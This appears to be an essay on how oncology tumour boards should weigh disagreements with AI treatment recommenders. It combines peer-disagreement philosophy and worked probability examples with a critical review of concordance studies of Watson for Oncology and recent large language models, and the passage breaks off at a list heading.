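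Elga (2006) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that people should give the verdict of someone they consider an equally good judge the same weight as their own. He imagines two people who consider each other equally good judges of horse races. They watch a long series of races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. If one of them was 70% confident in his own verdict each time they disagreed, he would eventually conclude that he had the better record, even though he never learned the result of any race. Elga finds this absurd. A tumour board would make the same mistake if it assumed it was right in most of its disagreements with a recommender and then cited those disagreements as evidence of the recommender's faults.

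Defenders of steadfast views think a person can sometimes keep her opinion when a peer disagrees. Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that whoever has judged the evidence correctly may do so. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, takes a more moderate position, his version of the total evidence view. Suppose two people share evidence that makes some claim unlikely. One rightly gives the claim a probability of 20%, while the other misreads the evidence and gives it 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly accepts that the first person should move a little, because a peer's dissent is a sign that she may have made a mistake. But he thinks it implausible that she should move as far as the person who did make one.

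Kelly's view is hard for clinicians to apply. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, points out that it gives no method for weighing the original evidence against the other party's opinion, and that a clinician in a disagreement can hardly know whether she is the one who reasoned correctly. Kelly's view works best when someone can check the evidence. If the board discovers that the recommender used another patient's receptor result, it has no reason to compromise. Elga would agree, because his version of the equal weight view takes account of the circumstances of a disagreement, such as one friend announcing that each diner owes more than the whole bill. Philosophers have since largely criticised views like Elga's and Christensen's, according to *more hope for conciliationism*, which defends them.

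Christensen uses a medical example to test whether two people can disagree and both be reasonable, so that neither has to move. Two doctors examine the same seriously ill patient. One theory of his illness is simpler and the other fits the data slightly better. The first doctor gives the simpler theory a 65% probability and his colleague gives it 35%. The simpler theory calls for an excruciatingly painful treatment. Christensen thinks the first doctor cannot comfortably admit that his colleague's 35% has just as much support as his own 65% and then order the treatment anyway. The doctor should either find fault with her reasoning or move towards her view. The same goes for an oncologist who says that the recommender "just weighs things differently" and then prescribes what she had already planned.

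### Whether a recommender can be a peer

Philosophers often define peers as people who are equally intelligent, thorough and free from bias. Pozzi and colleagues note that these concepts hardly apply to an AI system. Elga counts someone as a peer if you think that, supposing the two of you disagree, you are equally likely to be mistaken. This definition avoids the problem because you can find out how often a recommender has been mistaken without knowing whether it is intelligent.

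The board and the recommender also rarely have the same information. Mishra suggests that a clinician should first judge the case using only the system's data, compare her judgement with the system's, and then add what else she knows. This is sensible, although a surgeon who examined the patient that morning may find it difficult to set aside what she learned.

It is also unclear how close two records have to be for a model and a clinician to count as peers. Mishra cites a review of studies in diagnostic imaging in which the best models detected 87% of disease and the best clinicians 86.4%. The models correctly cleared 92.5% of healthy patients and the clinicians 90.5%. Any cut-off between "peer" and "superior" would be arbitrary when the figures are this close.

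Elga's general principle doesn't need a cut-off. When you learn that an adviser disagrees with you, your probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have given, before thinking about this case, to being right in a disagreement of this kind. That probability is 50% if the adviser is a peer, and otherwise it should be based on the record. So the board needs to know how often it has been right when the recommender disagreed with it, which it can't work out from its overall accuracy.

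### Working out who is right

Suppose there are two treatments, and exactly one is correct for each patient. In this invented example, the board chooses the correct one for 85% of patients and the recommender for 90%. Out of 1,000 patients, the board chooses the wrong one for 150 and the recommender for 100. How often they disagree depends on how many patients they both get wrong.

Assume first that their errors are independent, meaning that the recommender does equally well on the patients the board gets right and on those it gets wrong. The probabilities can then simply be multiplied:

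- Both are right for 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5% of patients.
- Only the board is right for 0.85 × 0.10 = 8.5%.
- Only the recommender is right for 0.15 × 0.90 = 13.5%.
- Both are wrong for 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5%.

They disagree about 8.5% + 13.5% = 22% of patients. The board is right in 8.5 ÷ 22, or about 39%, of those disagreements.

Now assume that their errors overlap, so that both are right for 83% of patients. The board is right for 85% in total, so it alone is right for 2%. By the same subtraction, the recommender alone is right for 7%, and both are wrong for the remaining 8%. They therefore disagree about only 9% of patients, and the board is right in 2 ÷ 9, or about 22%, of those disagreements.

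| Out of 1,000 patients | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 765 | 830 |
| Only the board right | 85 | 20 |
| Only the recommender right | 135 | 70 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 80 |
| Disagreements | 220 | 90 |
| Board's chance of being right when they disagree | 39% | 22% |
| Chance that a shared verdict is right when they agree | 98% | 91% |

A board that is right 85% of the time should therefore lower its confidence to 39% or 22% when the recommender disagrees. That is a large drop for a gap of only five percentage points in accuracy. With these two accuracies, the board's chance of being right can be between 0% and 40%, depending on the overlap.

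When a board and a recommender disagree, the board's chance of being right is 0% if the recommender is right about every patient the board is right about and some others as well. Mishra calls such a system strictly superior and argues that the clinician should defer to it completely. If a system is more accurate overall but sometimes wrong where she is right, she should move only part of the way. She may therefore have to move further towards a strictly superior system than towards a more accurate one that is not strictly superior, although Mishra concedes that a big enough difference in accuracy might reverse this. Strict superiority would be hard to establish in practice. Suppose a recommender had been right in all 50 of its disagreements with a board. If the board's true chance of being right in each disagreement was one in 20, a run like that would still happen about 8% of the time.

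Studies that report only the accuracy of each party omit the figure clinicians most need, which is how often each is right when they disagree. Mishra asks developers to publish, for each case, the system's recommendation, the human's judgement and which was right. Researchers can compare the two sets of verdicts on old cases without doctors having to use the system. For treatment decisions, finding out which verdict was right is harder than comparing them.

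#### Why errors overlap

Errors can overlap for ordinary reasons. In the opening example, the board and the recommender used the same pathology report, so a mistake in it would lead to errors in both judgements. They may also follow the same guideline or be less accurate for the same patients. If the recommender was trained on the board's past decisions, it will probably repeat many of the board's errors.

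Kelly makes a similar point about people. If students accept a claim because their teacher does, their opinions add no evidence beyond the teacher's. Many independent opinions are strong evidence, but "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". Similarly, a tumour board of 15 people may provide only two or three independent opinions.

Agreement between the board and the recommender is much less reassuring when their errors overlap. A shared verdict is right 98% of the time if their errors are independent, but 91% if they overlap. The recommender alone is right 90% of the time, so with overlapping errors the board's agreement adds almost nothing. Overlap also raises the number of patients for whom both are wrong from 15 to 80, and nothing in the meeting would draw attention to them.

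The order in which judgements are made can also create overlap between them. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians who saw an AI suggestion before forming their own judgement became more likely to defer to it. A board that wants its agreement with a recommender to be informative should record its own verdict before seeing the recommendation.

### Where the gain comes from

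Following the recommender changes nothing when it agrees with the board, so its advantage of 50 patients in 1,000 comes entirely from disagreements. If their errors are independent, following the recommender corrects 135 of the board's decisions and replaces 85 correct ones with wrong ones. If their errors overlap, those figures are 70 and 20. However good the recommender is, a board that overrides it at every disagreement will still be right for only 85% of patients.

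Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that an algorithm can outperform physicians only by contradicting them, but that physicians do not know how to use information that conflicts with what they already believe. An algorithm therefore has to make accurate recommendations and also change physicians' minds when they are wrong.

The arithmetic supports the first part of this and suggests why clinicians might be slow to appreciate a good recommender. Even if they could see which treatment was right, they would see that the recommender had made their decision worse in 22% or 39% of the cases where it changed the plan. But if the recommender became more persuasive without becoming more accurate, the board would also abandon more of its correct decisions. The board needs a way to tell disagreements where changing the plan would improve the decision from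 those where it would make the decision worse.

Clinicians sometimes change their judgement readily. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) describes an experiment with two treatments, labelled red and blue. A randomised trial favoured red, but a machine-learning model predicted that it wouldn't benefit the patient. When the side effects were similar, 66% of the clinicians switched to blue. When the model also predicted worse side effects from red, 88% switched. They made these choices before learning how the model was trained or tested.

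The labels may have encouraged the clinicians to switch, since the trial results appeared as "Population Level" and the model's as "Patient Level". The scenarios were also on paper, so switching had no consequences. Still, given this result, stubbornness is unlikely to be the main problem. Most of the clinicians fully adopted the model's recommendation, although they did not know how good the model was and so had no basis for deciding how far to move.

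The study *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes a more promising attitude among clinicians using a system that predicts the effects of treatment strategies. Those who found it most useful treated its output as one more piece of evidence alongside their own assessment. The worked example shows how to do that when there is a record of past disagreements.

### A fact that only the board knows

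Sometimes the board has information about the patient that the recommender lacks. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

Most facts about patients are less decisive than a broken leg. Suppose the woman in the opening example has nerve damage in her hands, which the proposed drugs might worsen, and the recommender has no input for it. Suppose also that facts of this kind were present in 40% of past disagreements where the board was right and 10% of those where the recommender was right. Such a fact is then four times as likely when the board is right as when the recommender is right.

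With independent errors, the odds that the board is right start at 85 to 135. Multiplying the first number by four gives 340 to 135, which raises the board's chance of being right from 39% to 340 ÷ 475, or about 72%, so the board should now keep its plan. With overlapping errors, the same fact changes the odds from 20 to 70 to 80 to 70, which makes the board only slightly more likely to be right than the recommender, with a 53% chance.

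The benefit of such exceptions differs even more between the two cases. If the clinician follows the board when there is a fact of this kind and the recommender otherwise, her accuracy rises from 90% to about 92% when errors are independent. When errors overlap, it rises only to 90.1%, or one more correct decision per 1,000 patients. With independent errors, an exception is worth making only if the fact is more than 1.6 times as likely when the board is right as when the recommender is right. With overlapping errors, the fact must be more than 3.5 times as likely.

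The factor of four has to be estimated from past disagreements, not from how important the fact feels. The board usually knows about the nerve damage when it makes its recommendation, so its 85% record already reflects such knowledge, and counting the fact again at full strength would exaggerate its importance. When the board has no such fact to point to, its chance of being right falls from 39% to about 30% in the independent case.

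Elga offers another way to use private information. In his example, a weather forecaster gives rain a 5% chance, unaware that you have seeded the clouds. You should believe what you think she would believe if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her 5% or ignore her. When a recommender has no field for a fact the clinician knows, the clinician has to guess how that fact would have changed the recommendation.

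#### How often such exceptions are right

Meehl worried that experts too often think they have found a "broken leg", a fact about the case that justifies overriding the formula. There seems to be no published count of how often clinicians are right when they override a treatment recommender for such a reason. The closest evidence comes from business, where machines recommend things like order quantities or box sizes.

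*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) reviews evidence that overriding the machine can improve results when people have better information than it does. Merchants seem to have more of an advantage when the machine has little historical data on a product. By analogy, a board's exceptions might deserve more weight for a rare cancer or a new drug. This is only a guess, because a merchant soon finds out whether the product sold, while an oncologist may never learn whether her exception was right.

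The same review describes a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a decision maker can fail to learn how good the machine is and go on overruling it indefinitely. Clinicians are at risk of this because they get little feedback on their overrides. If hospitals recorded the reason for every override, they could compare patient outcomes by reason, although that would not fully solve the problem.

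### What the calculation leaves out

#### Average accuracy and this patient

A recommender that is right for 90% of patients overall may be much more accurate for some than for others. Suppose it is right for 95% of the two-thirds of patients who have no other serious illness and for 80% of the rest, while the board is right for 85% of both groups. If errors are independent within each group, the board is right in 23% of disagreements about the healthier patients but in 59% of those about the sicker ones. An oncologist who knew only the averages would follow the recommender in both groups, and for the sicker patients she would be wrong to do so more often than not.

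Elga's principle allows for this because it concerns the kind of disagreement that has arisen. He gives the example of a friend who reasons badly in hot weather. If you disagree with her on a hot day, you should go by her record on hot days. This is difficult in practice because the more precisely a hospital describes the patient, the fewer comparable past disagreements it can learn from.

#### Calibration

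So far the verdicts have been yes or no, but clinicians and recommenders also have degrees of confidence. These are useful only if they are calibrated, which means that verdicts given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

Mishra considers a rule based on Bayes's theorem for combining a clinician's judgement with a model's. Suppose an oncologist is 70% confident that chemotherapy is correct, which is odds of 7 to 3. A model that is right 75% of the time, whichever treatment is correct, recommends against it. The model is three times as likely to recommend against chemotherapy when it is wrong as when it is correct, so the odds become 7 to 9 and her confidence falls to 44%.

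Mishra objects that the rule ignores the clinician's own reliability, but the objection holds only if clinicians are not calibrated. Under the rule, three clinicians who are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time would all move from 70% confidence to 44%. Mishra finds this hard to accept because the best of them is more reliable than the model and the worst is less reliable. But if all three are calibrated, the 70% already accounts for their reliability. The best clinician will be more than 70% confident in most of her cases, and when she says 70% she is as likely to be wrong as the others are when they say it. If the weakest clinician is not calibrated, and is right only 60% of the time when she says 70%, she should start from 60% and end at 33%.

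The rule also assumes that the model's errors are independent of the clinician's. To apply the rule properly, a hospital needs to know how accurate the clinician and the model each are at each level of confidence. Mishra recommends that studies report this accuracy, but admits that it is harder to measure for people.

#### Several acceptable options

Pozzi and colleagues describe a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung, chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. An imaginary recommender proposes a full dose of blood thinners, while an experienced doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. Guidelines leave the choice to the doctor. A short course of blood thinners is also possible.

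The two-option calculation does not fit a case like this. If both plans are acceptable, the disagreement is no evidence that either the doctor or the recommender made a mistake, and neither judgement has to change. If only the short course is right, both plans are wrong, and evidence against the doctor's plan need not support the recommender's. Pozzi and colleagues rightly want clinicians to consider both possibilities before trying to choose between the two plans.

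#### The costs of being wrong

The more probable view is not always the one to act on. In the opening example, the board recommended tablets alone and the recommender proposed chemotherapy. Here, "right" means only being correct about whether chemotherapy would prevent a relapse. If their errors are independent and there are no special facts about the case, there is a 61% chance that the patient needs chemotherapy and a 39% chance that she doesn't.

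Suppose she considers needless chemotherapy twice as bad as missing chemotherapy that would have helped. Choosing chemotherapy then has an expected harm of 0.39 × 2 = 0.78, compared with 0.61 × 1 = 0.61 for the tablets alone. The tablets are the better choice for her even though the recommender is probably right about the relapse. Many patients would consider missing helpful chemotherapy the worse mistake, which would strengthen the case for chemotherapy. Her oncologist's beliefs should move by the same amount whichever mistake she considers worse.

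### When the recommender should revise its answer

By the same calculation, a recommender that is right 90% of the time should lower the probability it gives its own proposal when the board disagrees, to 61% if their errors are independent and to 78% if they overlap. A display that still shows 90% next to the board's dissent is therefore too high. If the board agrees, the figure should rise to 98% with independent errors or 91% with overlapping ones.

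If the board disagrees but gives no new facts, the recommender should keep its proposal, which is still 61% likely to be right with independent errors and 78% with overlapping ones. If the board also supplies a fact that is four times as likely when the board is right, those probabilities fall to 28% and 47%. The recommender should then propose the board's treatment in both cases, though only narrowly with overlapping errors. A system designed for selective deferral would need the same figures to decide which cases to pass on.

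If the board and the recommender use the same facts and the same record of past disagreements, they should arrive at the same probability. If they don't, one of them is probably using information that the other lacks, and that information is worth identifying. Each should also revise only once, using the other's original verdict. If the board moves towards the recommender and the recommender then treats the board's new opinion as fresh support, the recommender counts its own verdict twice.

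Clinicians may also override a recommendation for reasons other than doubt about the treatment. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) gives the example of a system that recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug for diabetes and heart failure. One doctor accepts the evidence for the drug but overrides the system and refers the patient to a cardiologist because he does not trust his own skill in managing it. If 35 out of 50 doctors did the same for this reason, a system that only counted overrides would stop recommending a good drug. A tumour board might likewise reject a treatment because the hospital cannot provide it. The recommender should lower its probability only if the board thinks the treatment is wrong for the patient, so it needs the board's reason as well as its decision.

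## What agreement with a tumour board shows

To use these calculations, a hospital needs to know who was right when its board and the recommender disagreed in the past. Most studies of treatment recommenders measure something easier, called concordance, which is the share of cases in which the recommender and a tumour board propose the same or an acceptably similar treatment. Researchers treat the board's decision as the reference standard for marking the recommender right or wrong.

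When a recommender is scored on agreement with a tumour board, every departure from the board counts as an error, as it does for models that predict a board's decisions. Against the invented board from the last section, a perfect recommender would score only 85%. The imperfect recommender would score 78% if its errors were independent of the board's and 91% if they overlapped, even though its accuracy is the same in both cases. Half of that 13-point difference comes from false confirmation, where the recommender and the board agree on a wrong plan and so make it look safer.

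### How researchers measure concordance

In a typical study, researchers give the recommender summaries of cases that a tumour board has already discussed, leaving out the board's decisions, and count how often the recommender's plan matches the board's. The rate of agreement depends heavily on the study's method.

Studies often exclude difficult cases before the comparison starts. *Large Language Model Versus Multidisciplinary Team* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) began with 269 pancreatic cancer cases from a Chinese hospital and analysed the 125 whose records were complete enough for a standard prompt. A chatbot labelled ChatGPT-5.2 matched the board's broad plan in 119 of them, or 95.2%. Liu and colleagues warn that this is probably too optimistic, since the other 144 cases may have been more ambiguous or complex. If the model had agreed with the board on 70% of those (an invented figure),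 agreement across all 269 would have been 82%. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* similarly identified 373 patients with stomach cancer, then excluded 63 whom the system did not cover and 75 with incomplete data.

Whoever summarises a long hospital record for a recommender does part of its work by picking out the relevant facts, which may be harder than choosing a treatment from them. But a summary can also leave out things that the board knew. In *Concordance between GPT-4 and a multidisciplinary tumor board in pancreatic cancer*, Gehrisch, Kirkgöz and colleagues (2026) gave the model little beyond what was on the board's referral form, while the board also had a radiologist's reading of the scans and a live discussion. None of the 45 forms recorded what the patient wanted.

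Broad treatment categories make agreement easier. Liu and colleagues used five, and did not check whether the model chose the right drugs, doses or order of treatments. For a patient whose cancer has spread, the stage of the disease largely determines the category, and the model and the board agreed on all 22 such patients. The model was not compared with a simple set of guideline rules, so we cannot tell whether it did better than those rules would have. Liu and colleagues therefore call 95.2% an upper bound.

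Researchers also have to decide whether a similar plan counts as a match. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a review, lists a lung cancer system whose probabilistic version matched the recorded treatment exactly in 27% of cases, and in 76% when partial matches counted. ESMO Daily Reporter gives full agreement as 54.7% and partial agreement as 33% in the Hyderabad study of 106 patients, so concordance was either 55% or 88%, depending on the definition.

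### Watson for Oncology

IBM developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and released it in 2015. The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, describes what went into it: national treatment guidelines, the cancer centre's own guidelines, medical literature that the centre had selected, and more than 1,000 training cases. The system considered over 100 facts about a patient and sorted the possible treatments into three colours. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* explains them as follows:

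- **Green**, "recommended": treatments with strong evidence behind them.
- **Amber**, "for consideration": alternatives that an oncologist might judge suitable.
- **Red**, "not recommended": treatments with a specific contraindication or strong evidence against them.

The system gave no recommendation for cases outside its scope. A green rating meant roughly that specialists at one New York hospital would favour the treatment, so it reflected whatever value judgements they had made.

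The best-known test took place at Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru, India, which had adopted Watson to support its oncologists. The hospital's board had 12 to 15 oncologists who met weekly (The ASCO Post, *SABCS 2016*). *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared the board's decisions on 638 breast cancers from 2014 to 2016 with Watson's 2016 advice on the same cases. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked for IBM or had retired from it. Healio (2016) reports that the oncologists who entered the cases into Watson did not know what the board had discussed.

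Somashekhar and colleagues reported 93% concordance, which became the headline figure. In a critique of the paper, *Journal Review* (2018), Coiera points out two much lower figures in the same data. The patient numbers below are calculated from the percentages, so they are approximate.

| What counted as agreement | Concordance | Patients out of 638 |
|---|---|---|
| The board's original choice was green | 46% | 293 |
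| The board's original choice was green or amber | 73% | 466 |
| Green or amber, after the board reviewed the discordant cases again | 93% | 593 |

The second row also counts amber options as agreement, which adds 27 percentage points to the first. That may be reasonable, since a board and a recommender can both be right while favouring different treatments. But Coiera could not tell from the paper how many amber options Watson usually listed. A match would be informative if Watson listed only two, but with ten, the board's choice would often be among them by chance.

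Coiera has other complaints about the method. Manipal's researchers left out several rare types of breast cancer because Watson had no training on them, so the result does not apply to all breast cancers. They also did not check whether two people would have entered the same patient's details in the same way.

Agreement varied widely between groups of patients. Counting both green and amber as agreement, the board's original decisions matched Watson for 79% of patients whose cancer had not spread, but for only 46% of those with metastatic disease. Somashekhar attributed such differences to some types of cancer having more treatment options, which leaves more room to disagree. Agreement also tended to decline with patients' age. Coiera suggests that the board may have been avoiding aggressive treatment for older patients with other illnesses, which Watson might not have taken into account.

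#### Why agreement rose from 73% to 93%

Watson gave all its advice in 2016, but the board had made some of its decisions two years earlier, so a new drug or guideline could have caused a disagreement. The board therefore reviewed every case of disagreement again in 2016. This second review was blinded, which should mean that members did not know what Watson had recommended. If so, they were not deferring to it, unlike boards that change a decision after seeing a system's advice.

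In about 127 of the roughly 172 discordant cases, or nearly three quarters, the board now chose something on Watson's green or amber list. Newer evidence is a plausible reason for many of these changes, but a board can also change its mind because different members attend or because a close decision goes the other way the second time. If the members knew that they were seeing only cases where Watson had disagreed, they also had a hint that their first answer might be wrong.

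The board could have separated these explanations by recording which trial, drug or guideline led to each change. Comparing the years would also help. If newer evidence was the main reason, decisions from 2014 should have changed much more often than decisions from early 2016, which had had little time to go out of date.

Coiera's main objection is that the board did not re-review the 466 cases where it had originally agreed with Watson. Some of those decisions might also have changed, but because they were left out, agreement could rise but not fall. If the board had moved away from Watson's options in 10% of the 466 cases, the final figure would have been 86% instead of 93%. At 20% it would have been 78%, and at 27% the whole rise would have disappeared.

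How serious this is depends on why the board changed its mind. Watson was using the evidence of 2016, so newer evidence would probably have overturned few of the older board decisions that it accepted. Ordinary inconsistency, however, could affect any of the board's decisions. The 93% is therefore roughly right if newer evidence explains most of the changes and considerably too high if it does not, but readers cannot tell which from the study.

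Coiera concludes that only the 73% is usable. That seems slightly too harsh, because cases where the board's old decision was out of date count against Watson in that figure. If green and amber options both count as agreement, the true figure for 2016 probably lies between the two. Either way, it measures how closely a Bengaluru board's practice resembled a New York hospital's. Andrew Norden of IBM, a co-author of the paper, made a similar point in Fierce Biotech's *Study*, saying that the study was not designed to show that the machine or the doctors were right. But he thought the high agreement, then 90%, validated the system as useful.

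#### Boards compared with individual clinicians

*A systematic review of concordance studies using Watson for Oncology* (Draulis, Rhee and colleagues, 2020), from IBM, combined nine studies of breast cancer from China, India and Thailand. Watson agreed with tumour boards in 90.7% of 1,528 cases but with individual clinicians in 59.9% of 2,899. The reviewers took this as a sign that boards follow evidence and guidelines more closely than clinicians who decide alone.

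This may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Two studies from Manipal supplied 1,258 of the 1,528 board cases, and one Chinese study supplied 1,997 of the 2,899 cases from individual clinicians, so the review largely compares one Indian hospital group with one set of Chinese doctors. Without those three studies, Watson's agreement is about 83% with boards and 71% with individual clinicians, and the gap shrinks from 31 percentage points to about 12. The remaining studies still differ in country and patients. The 93% agreement at Manipal was also measured after the second review, which could only raise it.

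Even if boards agree with Watson more often, this doesn't show that their patients do better. Agreement would be higher if board members corrected one another's lapses, but also if groups favoured conventional treatments and Watson's recommendations did too.

#### Unsafe recommendations and the end of the product

By 2019, hospitals and clinics had installed Watson for Oncology at more than 200 sites, but its reputation had already suffered. In July 2018, the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM presentations that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations and attributed them partly to training with a small number of invented patients. In one example, a man with lung cancer was already bleeding severely, and Watson recommended a drug that can cause serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed that the example came from testing and that no real patient had received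 the advice. IBM later withdrew the product, and in 2022 it sold much of its health data business to an investment firm.

A recommender can have high concordance with a tumour board and still give unsafe advice, because a concordance rate counts a dangerous plan and a harmless variation equally, as one disagreement each. At Manipal, where concordance was 93%, the board and Watson still disagreed about the treatment of about 45 patients, and the rate does not indicate what would have happened to them on Watson's plan.

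### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now run the same kind of study on large language models, often with fewer patients. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (2026) is one of the larger ones, with 300 patients at a Turkish hospital. In *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, Palzer, Genchev and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 100 patients in Aachen, half with bile duct cancer and half with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) compared both a model and a board with German guidelines.

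| Study | Model | Patients | Who compared the plans | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gehrisch and colleagues | GPT-4 | 45, pancreas | One blinded reviewer | 73% with the board |
| ESMO Daily Reporter on Hyderabad | GPT-4 or GPT-5 | 106, 21 cancer sites | Blinded assessment | 55% full and 33% partial, with the board |
| Liu and colleagues | "ChatGPT-5.2" | 125, pancreas | No blinding described | 95% with the board, on five broad categories |
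| *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* | Gemini 2.5; MedGemma 27B | 300, bowel | Two board members who did not know which model they were judging | 85%; 70% to 74%, with the board |
| Palzer and colleagues | GPT-5.4; Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50, bile duct | The study's authors | 80%; 56%, with the board |
| Palzer and colleagues | GPT-5.4; Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50, hepatocellular | The study's authors | 66%; 38%, with the board |
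| Krollmann and colleagues | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 30, digestive system | One surgical oncologist | 70% with guidelines; the board also 70% |

By October 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released newer general-purpose models than any of the GPT, Gemini and Claude versions in the table, so the results are out of date as measures of what language models can do. Newer models would not necessarily score higher, because a better model may agree with a board less often if the board is sometimes wrong.

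The percentages are also a poor way to rank the models, because Gemini 2.5 had the text of a treatment guideline in its prompt and MedGemma, a smaller model that Google trained for medicine, did not. The difference between them may be due to the guideline. Senior board members in the same study rated safety separately from agreement, an improvement on the Watson studies. They judged 84% of Gemini's recommendations safe, and about 62% of MedGemma's. But they belonged to the board that had set the reference standard, and may have been inclined to see a departure from its habits as a risk.

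In the Aachen study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower largely because it kept asking for more tests. It did so for 22 of the 50 patients with bile duct cancer, while the board did so for three. Such requests can delay treatment, but they are a different kind of disagreement from proposing the wrong operation. The board also chose surgery for four patients with bile duct cancer for whom GPT-5.4 did not. All four cases count equally against GPT-5.4, although surgeons removed the whole tumour in only two and found during the operation that the cancer was inoperable in the other two.

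#### Where GPT-4 and the Hamburg board disagreed

Gehrisch and colleagues ran their study in Hamburg between September 2024 and March 2025. They sorted every recommendation into one of four groups: surgery, drug treatment before possible surgery, palliative drug treatment, or more tests. GPT-4's recommendation matched the board's in 33 of the 45 cases.

Some of those matches would have happened by chance. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

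κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when two parties agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The Hamburg kappa was 0.64 with observed agreement of 73%, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 26% of cases. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but the board's decisions are still used as the standard.

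In 10 of the 12 disagreements, the board wanted surgery or more tests. GPT-4 differed from the board in 7 of the 19 cases where the board recommended surgery and 3 of the 6 where it wanted more tests, but in only 1 of 10 cases for each of the two kinds of drug treatment. Gehrisch and colleagues suggest that metastatic disease usually leads to standard drug treatment, whereas decisions about surgery depend more on the individual patient. Surgical decisions also depend on how a radiologist and a surgeon read the scan, and GPT-4 had only the written report.

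The researchers then gave GPT-4 the abstracts of 41 major studies on pancreatic cancer and asked it to reconsider. Its recommendation changed for only one patient, and the new recommendation still did not match the board's. GPT-4 never cited 31 of the abstracts. A lack of published evidence was evidently not the main reason for the disagreements.

#### Departing from guidelines together

Krollmann and colleagues studied 30 patients in Brandenburg who had already had surgery for cancer of the pancreas, stomach or bowel. A surgical oncologist worked out what the German guidelines recommended for each patient. The tumour board and GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had the guideline documents available, each followed the guidelines fully in 21 cases. Both did so in 17 cases, so the model alone departed from the guidelines in four, the board alone in four, and both in five.

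If the departures were independent, both parties would depart in about 2.7 of the same cases on average (9 × 9 ÷ 30). Both departed in five, but with so few patients, five or more would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the result is suggestive at best. If the departures were errors, the result fits the worry in the previous section that the two parties' errors overlap.

Many of the departures from the guidelines may not have been mistakes. The guidelines sometimes leave the decision open, for example on whether a patient needs chemotherapy after the operation. Other cases may have been so unusual that a sensible doctor would depart from the guideline. In the 17 cases where the model and the board both followed the guidelines, the treatment was not necessarily correct, because a guideline can be wrong for a particular patient. Even when both departed from the guidelines in the same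 case, they may have chosen different treatments.

The model sometimes gave different recommendations for the same case. The researchers ran every case three times and used the majority answer. They also repeated the comparison with a European and an American guideline, which gave 90 combinations of patient and guideline. All three runs agreed completely in 61 of these (68%). A clinician who asks once may therefore get a recommendation that would change if they asked again. Palzer and colleagues and Liu and colleagues report only one answer per case, so some of the disagreements they found may be due to variation between runs.

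#### A system that looks up past board decisions

HemaGuide, a system for blood cancers, gives a language model access to guidelines and, for some cases, to more than 2,000 past tumour board discussions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *LLM Agent Shows Concordance With Tumor Board Decisions in Hematologic Malignancies* (2026) reports agreement with the board in 81.8% of 555 cases at a second hospital. Agreement was 82.8% for 64 consecutive patients in a one-month silent trial, in which the system ran alongside ordinary care without affecting it.

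Taking every patient in order avoids the selection problem in Liu and colleagues' study. Testing at a second hospital shows that the system did not just learn one board's habits, but the test cannot reveal a mistaken habit that both hospitals' boards share.

### How much boards vary

The evidence suggests that tumour boards vary quite a lot in their decisions, so using one as the reference standard matters more than it would if all competent boards decided the same way.

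Tumour boards' decisions can differ from guidelines. The Brandenburg board departed at least partly from the German guidelines for 9 of 30 patients. The Sydney board described earlier matched two international guidelines on chemotherapy in only about half of its cases, though the guidelines often disagreed with each other.

Tumour boards also change their own earlier decisions. When the board at Manipal reviewed cases a second time, it changed its recommendation for 127 of the 638 patients, about a fifth. This is a minimum, because it did not review 466 of the cases again. Some of the changes were surely improvements that reflected new evidence, so a fifth is not an estimate of how inconsistent the board was. But the changes show that its original decisions were an unstable standard for judging Watson. For those 127 patients, the same advice from Watson would be marked wrong against the board's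 first decision and right against its second.

It is harder to tell how much boards differ from each other, because none of the Watson or language-model studies described here tested this directly by giving several boards the same patients. In the IBM review, agreement with Watson ranged from 79% at one hospital to 98% at another, but the patients and methods varied too, so the range is only weak evidence that the boards' practices differ.

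*Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* provides another hint, from three breast cancer experts who reviewed 88 cases. One had worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering, where Watson's advice came from. She chose Watson's green option 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the others. The difference could be due to chance, but it is in the direction we would expect if doctors carry habits from one hospital to the next.

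A concordance rate is hard to judge without knowing how often two equally expert boards would agree with each other. If they would agree on 80% of patients, a recommender that agreed with one of them on 78% would be doing about as well as another board, but if they would agree on 97%, the same 78% would be poor. A study could measure this by having a second board judge the same cases. This would not show which board was right, but it would give researchers a better basis for judging a concordance rate than whether it exceeds 70%.

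### What a disagreement may mean

When the plans differ, the reason may be any of the following:

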